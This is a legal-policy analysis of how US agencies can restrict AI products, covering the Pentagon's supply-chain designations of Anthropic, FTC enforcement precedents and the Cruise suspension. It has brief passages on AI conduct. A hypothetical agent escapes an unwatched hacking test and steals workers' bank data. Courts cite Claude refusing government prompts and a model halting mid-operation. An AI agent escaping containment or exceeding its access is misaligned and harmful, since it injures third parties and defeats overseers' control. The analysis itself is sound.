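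Neither § 3252 nor § 4713 restricts sales to the public, but § 4713 may restrict contractors more. According to Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* (2026), government lawyers conceded that § 3252 does not stop a contractor from using Claude in its other business, or even from using it under a general license to write software for a military system. A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* warns that an aggressive reading of § 4713 might cover that last use.

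Hegseth's announced ban on commercial activity between Anthropic and military contractors went much further than either statute. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) discloses that Google and Amazon's cloud company each own at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock. Both also sell cloud services to the Pentagon, and Anthropic runs its models on their computers. Enforcing the ban could have forced both companies to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon as customers, and might have taken Claude offline for everyone. The government later conceded that no statute authorized the ban.

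### Judge Lin's ruling

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco struck down the § 3252 designation. She read the statute as aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". The Pentagon had based the designation on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic could poison a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon tests each new Claude model before using it.

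The procedure was also poor. The record contained no discussion of milder measures. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The day after the designation, he emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin found the email hard to reconcile with a genuine fear of sabotage.

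Lin also held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process and unlawfully retaliated against it for its speech. Hegseth had attacked the company's "arrogance" and "rhetoric", and Michael had complained in a memorandum about its conduct in the press. Lin entered final judgment and vacated the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). She also blocked the presidential order and Hegseth's ban on contractors, but left the Pentagon free to use ordinary procurement to stop buying Claude.

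### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On September 25 the government won the other case, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), by two votes to one, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes their reasoning. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic argued that it had no remote kill switch, but the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use old versions forever.

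The majority also relied on past incidents, noting that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One incident that the government cited repeatedly in the San Francisco case was fairly mild, however. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But a refusal during a military operation could be much worse. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of a model shutting down and causing an operation to fail.

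Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it refers to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, which would not include a contractor openly enforcing restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to accept the secretary's terms or risk the same label.

The majority can fairly say that Congress chose broader words in 2018 than in 2010. But every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading almost any of them could qualify, and the main limit is the secretary's own judgment. Kevin Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) similarly faults the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court,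 made a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

### Why both rulings can stand

The two courts reviewed different designations under different definitions. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252, the narrower statute. A supplier can therefore fall outside § 3252 because it is not a saboteur, but still fall within § 4713 because its restrictions could stop a product from working.

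The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile because they give conflicting accounts of decisions that the same officials made in the same week. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticizing them. The D.C. Circuit found that officials had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, and that a chance to respond afterward satisfied due process. Both rulings can remain in force because neither court is bound by the other, and only a higher court can settle the conflict.

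Neither case is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take it, noting that since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive. In the other case, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

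For now, the September ruling is a precedent for the power to exclude an American AI company from military supply chains, but not for punishing recklessness. The Pentagon objected that Anthropic was too restrictive, and nobody accused the company of releasing a dangerous product to the public.

The same statute might apply more easily to a careless developer. If a company secured its models so badly that a hacker could tamper with them, an agency could argue that "any person" might sabotage the product, without reading the word "manipulate" broadly. The remedy would be the same, however. The agency could remove the model from its own systems and from its contractors' work for it, but everyone else could keep using it.

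### Technology from foreign adversaries

The Commerce Department can end sales to the public, but this power applies to foreign technology. A 2019 executive order lets it prohibit transactions in information and communications technology from companies owned by, controlled by, or subject to the jurisdiction or direction of a foreign adversary, such as China, Russia or Iran. Commerce must find an undue risk of sabotage or of catastrophic damage to critical infrastructure or the digital economy, or another unacceptable risk to national security or Americans' safety.

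Commerce first used this power to ban a particular company's products in June 2024, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. Antivirus software has deep access to a computer and constantly receives updates from its maker. Commerce reasoned that the Russian government could force Kaspersky to hand over customers' data, install malicious code or withhold updates. Commerce did not have to prove that any of this had happened. Kaspersky denied being a threat and offered to let outsiders verify its products, but Commerce decided that no such safeguard would be enough.

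The ban prohibited Kaspersky from making new sales in the United States after July 20 and required it to stop updating existing customers' software on September 29. Those customers could legally keep the program, but antivirus software without updates soon loses most of its value. The company closed its US business.

Excluding a company from government work does not stop it from selling to the public. In 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove Kaspersky products, and Congress banned them from government systems. Kaspersky kept selling to American households and businesses for almost seven years.

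Commerce could ban a Chinese chatbot, as it banned Kaspersky software. It could arguably also stop an American cloud company from offering a Chinese model, because the rules cover where the technology comes from as well as who sells it. The rules would not reach the leading US developers, even after a dangerous mistake, because they build their own models and no foreign adversary controls them.

### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

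Commerce's power over Kaspersky comes from a broader law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which also authorizes most US economic sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. The president may then block or regulate transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest.

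Courts rarely question a president's declaration of an emergency, so the first requirement is easier to meet than it sounds. An American model's escape from an American test would be a weak basis for a declaration, but a president could point to foreign hackers stealing the model or using it for attacks. The requirement of a foreign interest is the more serious limit. An order could forbid a developer to serve customers in China, or perhaps all foreign customers, as the June export order did. It would not naturally cover an American using an American company's chatbot. The government might argue that foreign investors give other countries an interest in the developer, but using that theory to shut down a domestic product would be a drastic step. The Supreme Court also read the act narrowly in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), holding that it does not authorize tariffs.

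Even for foreign users, the act does not let the president regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials" in any format. Congress added this exemption in 1988 to protect books, films and similar works, and later broadened it to cover newer media. In 2020 two federal judges relied on it when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban TikTok.

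A developer would have a good argument that the exemption protects a chatbot's answers, because they look like information. The government could reply that Treasury's sanctions regulations generally limit the exemption to materials "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot writes its answer only after the customer asks. The exemption also excludes some items subject to export controls. No court has yet applied these rules to an AI model, and a president who wanted to restrict foreign access would probably find export law simpler to use.

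### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to supply the Korean War, mainly lets the government compel companies to act rather than prohibit conduct. The president can require a company to accept government orders and fill them before its other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. The act also lets the government demand information about industry.

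In February, Hegseth threatened to use the act to obtain more access to Claude, with fewer limits. Lin observed that this would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, days before Hegseth declared the company a threat. Using the act this way might not have worked. Commerce's regulations generally let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something the supplier does not provide. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that a Claude retrained for autonomous weapons was not a product it sold. But Commerce can override such a refusal, and no court has considered how the rules apply to an AI model.

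President Biden used the Defense Production Act's information powers in October 2023. In Executive Order 14110, he directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, the most powerful models. The initial threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Developers had to report their training plans, their protections for model weights and the results of their safety tests. Commerce began with surveys, and in September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports.

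The order did not let Commerce reject a model or delay its release, whatever a company reported. Supporters saw the reports as an early warning system, while critics objected that Congress had meant the act for defense supplies, not supervising commercial technology. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before Commerce finished the rule.

The allocation power in the Defense Production Act could in theory interrupt a public product. If the government ordered a data center to use its computers for military work, a developer might have too little capacity left for its customers. But before using this power to control a civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. A finding that a model is dangerous would not satisfy that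 test.

### What losing government business costs a company

These laws mostly don't restrict what a US company offers the public, so their deterrent effect depends on how much the company needs the government as a customer. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the company told Lin's court that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least twenty times as much.

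Most of the difference comes from other customers. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with concerns after the announcements, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. A contractor may also find it easier to drop a supplier completely than to keep it out of particular projects. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

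The D.C. Circuit gave these losses less weight when it refused in April to suspend the § 4713 designation. It described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* also quotes the court saying the extent of the harm was "not fully clear".

Anthropic could apparently withstand the narrower exclusion, since the § 4713 designation did not stop it from preparing to go public. But its success is little evidence of how much the presidential order and the ban on contractors would have hurt it, because Lin had blocked both since March. Anthropic maintains that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

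Exclusion also has drawbacks for the government. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude, and by April the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos. Exclusion would be much less of a threat to a developer that sells mainly to consumers than it was to Anthropic.

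## What can the Federal Trade Commission order an AI company to stop?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can make an American company stop selling a product to the American public. None of the national security powers clearly allows this. The FTC once banned a drugstore chain from using facial recognition for five years, and it has required other companies to destroy their algorithms. To issue such orders, it has to show that the company deceived consumers or treated them unfairly, and showing that a product is dangerous is not enough by itself. It has not yet used either ground to take a frontier model off the market.

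### Deception and unfairness

Both theories come from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". The section covers most for-profit businesses, though not banks and a few other industries with their own regulators.

Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. It generally presumes that an express claim about a product matters to buyers, since the company chose to make it. Vague boasts, such as "the world's most thoughtful assistant", are safer for the company because nobody can show that they are false.

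The FTC has mostly applied this test to AI companies that exaggerate what their products can do. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. In early 2025 the FTC finalized an order requiring the company to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that the service matches a human lawyer unless it has evidence. The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy, from July 2026, also suggests that the agency regards accuracy as a matter for deception law.

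Under Section 5(n) of the FTC Act, which Congress added in 1994, a practice is unfair only if it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers", consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. A small loss to each of a million people can count as substantial injury. Because likely injury is enough, the FTC can act against a dangerous product before it harms anyone. But the agency must prove that the injury is likely, and a popular AI model would have large benefits to weigh against it.

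### How the FTC obtains an order

In the FTC's own proceeding, the commissioners issue a complaint if they vote that they have reason to believe a company has broken the law. An administrative law judge inside the agency then holds a trial, and the losing side can appeal to the commissioners. If the commissioners find a violation, they issue a cease-and-desist order, which the company has 60 days to challenge in a federal appeals court. A contested case can take years, and the company can usually continue the disputed conduct in the meantime.

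Section 13(b) of the act lets the FTC move faster by asking a federal district judge for an injunction when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. The judge considers how likely the FTC is to win and whether stopping the conduct would serve the public interest. A preliminary injunction can halt the conduct while the agency's own case proceeds, and in "proper cases" the judge can issue a permanent one.

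This is the closest thing the FTC has to an emergency suspension order, but the statute limits it to violations that are under way or about to happen. In 2019 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected the FTC's case against the drugmaker Shire ViroPharma because the conduct had ended years before and the FTC had not shown it was about to resume. A developer that had already called off a dangerous test could make the same argument.

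Most companies settle, and the FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* with Everalbum, a photo app company, shows the usual steps. FTC staff draft a complaint and negotiate an order with the company, which accepts it without admitting the allegations and gives up its right to appeal. The FTC publishes the documents for 30 days of public comment and can then make the order final. Everalbum's order was to last 20 years, the usual term. It required the company to file sworn reports and let FTC staff interview any willing employee, and it allowed the staff to pose as customers to check its compliance.

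A consent order can include restrictions that the FTC might have struggled to win at trial. This makes settlements useful to the agency but weak as precedents, because no judge has decided in a contested case whether the law allows those restrictions.

### Why a first violation usually carries no fine

The FTC generally cannot impose a civil penalty for a company's first violation of Section 5. The terms "unfair" and "deceptive" are broad, so a company may not know in advance exactly what they forbid. Under the act, the FTC therefore mainly orders a company to stop and seeks penalties if it does not. Once an order is final, each violation can cost more than $50,000, and each day of a continuing violation can count separately. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 over alleged breaches of an earlier order.

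The FTC can, however, seek penalties from a company that knowingly violates one of its consumer protection rules, and the law on children's online privacy works similarly. The agency can also seek penalties under Section 5(m)(1)(B) if the company knew that the FTC had already condemned the same conduct in a cease-and-desist order against someone else. Akin Gump's *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty* notes that Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, wanted the agency to use this provision. It would be of little use against a careless AI test, because settlements do not count as earlier orders and the FTC has never litigated a case about such a test.

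For decades the FTC got around the problem by asking judges to make companies give up money under Section 13(b). The Supreme Court ended this in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). A lower court had ordered payday lenders to pay about $1.27 billion for misleading borrowers about the cost of their loans. The justices unanimously held that Section 13(b) authorizes injunctions but not restitution or the surrender of profits. The FTC can still seek refunds under Section 19 of the act, but in an ordinary Section 5 case it must first win a cease-and-desist order and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. It probably could not show this if a developer honestly believed its test environment was secure.

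*AMG Capital* did not remove the FTC's power to stop conduct, but it may have weakened the case for model deletion. The Court described Section 13(b) as addressing future conduct, while deletion takes away something valuable a company gained from past conduct, which is why lawyers also call it algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC could reply that the violation continues as long as the company uses the model. That seems reasonable if the model embodies people's private data, but less so if the data barely influenced it.

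In a letter about the Everalbum settlement, the FTC again urged Congress to let it fine first-time offenders in privacy and data security cases.

### Model deletion

The FTC developed this remedy in its 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. Facebook users had taken a personality quiz after being told it would not collect their names or other identifying information. The quiz collected that information anyway, along with data about tens of millions of the users' friends, and the firm used the results to profile American voters. The FTC charged the firm with deception. The firm had filed for bankruptcy and did not contest the charges. The final order required it to destroy the data and any work product derived even partly from the data, including algorithms and equations. Like most FTC orders, it runs for 20 years, though the firm was already defunct.

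Everalbum, which was still in business, made Ever, an app that stored people's photos and grouped them by face. According to the FTC, the company turned this feature on by default and let only users in three US states and the European Union turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts, despite promising to delete them, and used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology that it sold to other businesses.

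The FTC again based its case on deception, because Everalbum had broken its promises about facial recognition and deletion. The 2021 order gave the company 90 days to destroy "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users, and to swear in writing that it had done so. Everalbum also had to get users' express consent before training any new facial recognition model on their pictures, except for products offered only outside the United States. As Akin Gump pointed out, Everalbum owed no money unless it later broke the order. It could stay in the same business and build new models from properly obtained data.

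WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, had to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. According to the Justice Department, WW and its subsidiary Kurbo marketed a weight management service to children as young as eight and illegally collected their health information. The government could obtain a penalty for a first offense because it brought the case under the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which requires notice to parents and their consent. A federal court approved the settlement on March 3, 2022, according to the FTC. The order gave WW 90 days to destroy any models developed even partly from the children's data, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022), by the law firm Wiley. It also barred WW from keeping data it collected in the future for more than a year after a child last used the service. The Future of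 Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies the case as the first model deletion under the children's privacy law.

Developers train frontier models on trillions of words, and nobody can reliably remove the influence of one batch of documents afterward. If the FTC used the phrase "in whole or in part" in an order against a chatbot trained on some unlawfully obtained messages, the developer would have to destroy the whole model and train another, perhaps at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. A judge might well consider that excessive if the messages made up a tiny share of the training data.

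Model deletion also addresses how a company obtained its data, not what the model can do. It would not apply to a model that helps people hack hospitals if the developer had obtained all the training data lawfully. A developer that deleted a model because of unlawfully obtained data could also lawfully train an equally dangerous replacement on other data.

### Rite Aid's five-year ban

The case against Rite Aid, a drugstore chain, is a better precedent for restricting a harmful deployment because it dealt with how the company used its technology. Between 2012 and 2020, according to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters. It built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them blurry pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. The system produced thousands of false matches, sometimes matching a customer to someone whose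 alleged offense had happened thousands of miles away. Employees followed innocent customers, searched them, ordered them out or called the police. False matches were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid's use of facial recognition was unfair because the company had failed to take reasonable precautions, not that the technology is unfair in itself. According to the agency, Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it or asked its suppliers whether they had, and it did not track false matches afterward. Rite Aid disputed the allegations. It said it had run a pilot program in a limited number of stores and had ended it before the FTC began investigating.

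The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars Rite Aid for five years from using any facial recognition for security or surveillance in its stores, pharmacies or online shops, or helping anyone else do so there. The ban does not cover systems that verify employees' identities with their consent, or that medical staff use only to provide care. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete its facial recognition images and any models derived from them, and 60 days to tell other companies that had received them to do the same.

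The order also sets terms for other biometric surveillance during the ban, and these would have applied to facial recognition if Rite Aid had returned to it afterward. The company must test such a system before using it and at least once a year afterward, under conditions that closely match real use. It must not deploy or keep using the system if it lacks "competent and reliable scientific evidence" that the results are likely to be accurate, or if it has reason to believe that errors could seriously harm consumers and it cannot fix the problem in time. In effect, these terms reverse the burden of proof, because the company would have to show in advance that a new system worked, and the FTC would not have to prove that it was dangerous.

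The FTC acted against Rite Aid both in federal court and through its own order. It sued in December 2023, and a judge entered the agreed injunction on February 26, 2024. On March 5, the FTC's *Decision* changed a 2010 order that had required Rite Aid to protect customers' data and that the agency said the company had broken. A violation could therefore bring contempt of court under the injunction or civil penalties under the Commission's order.

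The Rite Aid case has two weaknesses as evidence of what the FTC could do to an AI company. The ban did not interrupt anything, because Rite Aid had stopped using facial recognition about three years before the lawsuit. Rite Aid also agreed to the ban while it was in bankruptcy. The federal court that approved it is in Philadelphia and is bound by the appeals court that decided the Shire case, so a company determined to fight might have argued that the FTC was too late to seek an injunction. A frontier developer with billions of dollars at stake would be more likely to make that argument.

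### What Rytr means for tools that people misuse

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature that generated reviews and testimonials. In a September 2024 complaint, the FTC alleged that the feature added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, which meant the reviews would almost certainly be false (FTC, announcement of the final order). Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells's summary of the allegations. The FTC argued that Rytr had given its customers the means to deceive others, and that offering the feature was also unfair because it had little or no legitimate use.

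Rytr settled with the FTC, whose *Decision and Order* of December 16, 2024, barred it from advertising or selling any service "dedicated to or advertised, promoted, or offered as" generating reviews or testimonials. Rytr could still sell a general writing assistant. The order was to last 20 years. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman the following month.

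In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to reconsider past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December, Ferguson and the only other remaining commissioner, Mark Meador, set the Rytr order aside. Rytr agreed, so nobody in the proceeding defended the original decision. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes at least three situations in which a supplier may be liable for its customers' deception:

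- The supplier gives sellers misleading marketing material, which they use on consumers.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The two commissioners found that the complaint described none of these. Rytr had not written marketing material, and a tool that drafts a review for an honest customer to edit has a legitimate use. The complaint also did not allege that anyone had published a false review, or that Rytr knew of one. On unfairness, they found that the complaint did not adequately allege actual or likely injury to consumers, and they thought the original Commission had ignored the tool's benefits. They concluded that an order without a violation could only burden innovation.

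The point about missing evidence is strong because the complaint did not connect the thousands of suspicious-looking generated reviews to anyone who was deceived. Ferguson's comparison of Rytr to a maker of pencils or typewriters is less convincing, since a pencil does not make up details about a product its owner has never used. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) accused the agency of putting technology companies' profits ahead of people.

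For a general chatbot, the reversal means that the current FTC will not hold a developer liable merely because some users might commit fraud with it. The main exception is when the developer knows or has reason to know about the fraud, for example because it received credible reports that a particular customer was using its model to run fake investment schemes and kept serving that customer. Developers that monitor their models for misuse will often have such information, so ignoring their own alerts puts them at greater legal risk than the misuse itself.

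The reversal does not bind courts, and a later Commission could take a different view. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a ruling against a website that let people create checks without properly verifying that they controlled the bank accounts. The court held that the website had itself caused substantial injury when fraudsters used it to draw checks on other people's accounts. The FTC had far better evidence there than against Rytr, including hundreds of millions of dollars in checks from accounts that the website later froze for fraud. An AI developer with a comparable record of ignored warnings could expect little protection from the Rytr decision.

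### The inquiry into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC opened an investigation of AI companies in the summer of 2026. *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the news became public on September 30, one day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. Two weeks later, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing both companies over possible consumer protection violations.

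These subpoenas are civil investigative demands, which can require documents, written answers or testimony. A company can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow one. Each demand runs to about 50 pages, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026). The FTC wants documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The request for marketing material suggests that the FTC is considering a deception theory, since it could compare what the companies told customers with what their staff knew. The documents on incidents and safeguards would matter to both theories.

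On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, the latest publicly known step in its investigation. Anthropic was pitching its stock to investors the same day, and had warned them that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. It had also predicted that it would keep receiving a disproportionate share of government scrutiny. Curi thought the demand appeared to confirm this, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI received a similar subpoena, people at other AI companies also had to testify, and the FTC said it would send demands to more organizations.

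The FTC has not publicly accused either company of breaking the law, and the investigation could end quietly without a case.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company's website says, "We test our agents in sealed environments with no internet access, and our staff watch every test." During a hacking test that nobody is watching, an agent reaches the internet because a network setting is wrong. It breaks into a payroll provider and copies the bank details of 20,000 workers, some of whom lose money when the details leak.

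**Deception** would be the easier theory to prove because the statement is specific and was false. It does not matter that the company believed it or that the injured workers had never read it, because the test is whether the claim was likely to mislead the consumers who saw it. If the website had said only that the company "takes safety seriously", the FTC would have a much weaker case.

The company's best defense is that the claim was not material. Someone who pays for a chatbot to help with homework may not care how the company tests its next model. The FTC could answer that it presumes express claims to be material and that the company evidently thought the promise would attract customers. A business deciding whether to give the agent access to its network would also have an obvious reason to care. But if the claim appeared only in a technical paper for other researchers, the argument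 that it influenced consumers would be much weaker.

A deception case would also leave most of what went wrong unaddressed, because the violation is only the false promise. The company could comply in future by promising less, and a more careless competitor that had never said anything about its tests would not have committed deception.

An **unfairness** claim addresses the harm directly. Stolen money is a substantial injury, and the workers could not have avoided it because they did not know about the test. Causation is simpler than in Rytr's case because the company ran the agent itself and no customer misused it. Courts have accepted less direct causation. In 2015, for example, one let the FTC pursue the hotel chain Wyndham for weak security after criminals stole its guests' card details.

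The outcome would probably depend on how the benefits are assessed. The company would say that testing an agent's hacking ability protects everyone who might face that agent later. The FTC would say that the unfair practice was running the test without checking the connection or watching the agent, and that skipping those precautions saved only a little time and money. The FTC's description seems fairer, because the company could have learned the same things from a properly sealed test. The FTC's case would be weaker if the agent had escaped through a previously unknown flaw that careful engineers would also have missed.

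Section 5(n) also requires injury to consumers, and the workers clearly qualify. If the agent had copied only a software company's private code, as happened at Hugging Face, the FTC would have to treat a business as the injured consumer. It has done so for small businesses that fell for scams, but a large technology company would be a harder case. The FTC could instead argue that the same carelessness was likely to injure ordinary people in the future.

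If the FTC won or the company settled, the order could reuse many of the terms in the FTC's Rite Aid order. It could ban the company from testing agents' hacking abilities with safeguards off for a fixed period. After that, it could allow such tests only if an outside assessor had confirmed that the test machines had no route to the internet and that a person was watching with the power to cut them off. The company would have to delete the stolen data and any model it had trained on them, and stop making false claims about its tests.

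The terms of an FTC order would need to be precise. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required "reasonable" data security without saying what that meant. An order that required an AI company to test its agents "safely" might fail for the same reason.

The FTC would have a harder time taking the company's public chatbot offline. An order must be reasonably related to the violation, and the injury came from an internal test. To justify a deployment ban, the agency would need evidence that the public product was also likely to injure consumers, for example because it used the same agent and had the same tendency to break into other people's systems.

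## What can sector regulators and state governments stop?

An agency that already regulates a product usually has an easier task than the FTC, because its power over the product still applies when AI runs the product. In April 2023 the FTC, the Justice Department and two other federal agencies jointly said that their existing powers apply to automated systems. A bank regulator can stop a lender from using an AI model that discriminates, and the regulators of medicines and aircraft can keep unproven software out of an operating room or a cockpit. States have similar powers over insurance, the professions and the roads. In 2023 California used its power over the roads to halt the driverless taxis of Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled. The halt is the clearest US precedent for a safety regulator stopping an AI system already in public use.

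A general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside all of these regimes, because most of them define a product by its purpose. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. A company therefore needs the agency's permission to sell a program for finding tumors in scans, but generally doesn't need it for a chatbot that will give an opinion on the same scan, as long as the chatbot is marketed as a general assistant. An agency can still act against a hospital or bank that misuses the chatbot, but the model remains available to everyone else.

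### The Cruise collision

At about 9:30 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman in a San Francisco crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, ran over her and stopped. The car was supposed to pull out of traffic after a side impact, and its software had mistaken the collision for one. It started moving again and dragged the woman about 20 feet underneath it, at up to about 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

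Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what it had told officials. According to Cruise's summary of the firm's report, more than 100 employees, including some who gave the briefings, knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. The presenters planned to play a 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In three meetings a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. That afternoon the video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it, according to Luu's notes on the report.

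California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses companies to carry passengers, heard about the crash by telephone. The commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) states that a Cruise employee described the car as stopping immediately and left out the rest. The commission did not get a full account for 15 days. Cruise employees told Quinn Emanuel that the commission had declined an offer of the full video.

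Cruise also had to report the crash in writing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. The report had to cover events after the impact, but Cruise's did not mention the dragging, even though the company had sent NHTSA the full video about an hour earlier. A second report ten days later, filed by a paralegal whom nobody had told about the dragging, also left it out.

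### Suspension, recall and penalties

On October 24 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to test and deploy cars without a driver. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives separate grounds, including that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The DMV did not need a judge's approval, and the suspension took effect at once with no end date. Cruise could apply to get its permits back only after meeting the department's requirements. The order also automatically suspended Cruise's authority to carry passengers without a driver. Cruise could still test cars in California with a safety driver, but it soon paused all its driving nationwide.

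Other authorities acted over the following year.

| Authority | Measure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Indefinite suspension of driverless permits | Unsafe cars and misrepresentation |
| NHTSA, through a recall that Cruise filed | Repair of the software in 950 vehicles | The software could make a car move after a crash when it should stay still |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 fine | 15 days without a full account |
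| NHTSA | Consent order with a $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra oversight | Incomplete crash reports |
| US Attorney in San Francisco | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | A false report to NHTSA |

All three fines punished Cruise for what it told officials or left out, not for running over the woman. The fines total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that, according to SFist (2024), Cruise paid her in a settlement. The state commission's fine was the maximum, $7,500 a day, Claims Journal (2024) reported. The commission's earlier ruling had also cited a law allowing penalties of up to $100,000 per offense, although that law is written for public utilities.

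The investigations differ on whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward government. But in November 2024 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, that the company had accepted responsibility for a crime that includes intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. They differ partly because the law firm relied heavily on Cruise's attempts to play the video, while the charge concerned the written report, where a bad internet connection does not explain an omission. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms of its agreement with them within three years.

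### How much was due to the crash, and how much to the concealment?

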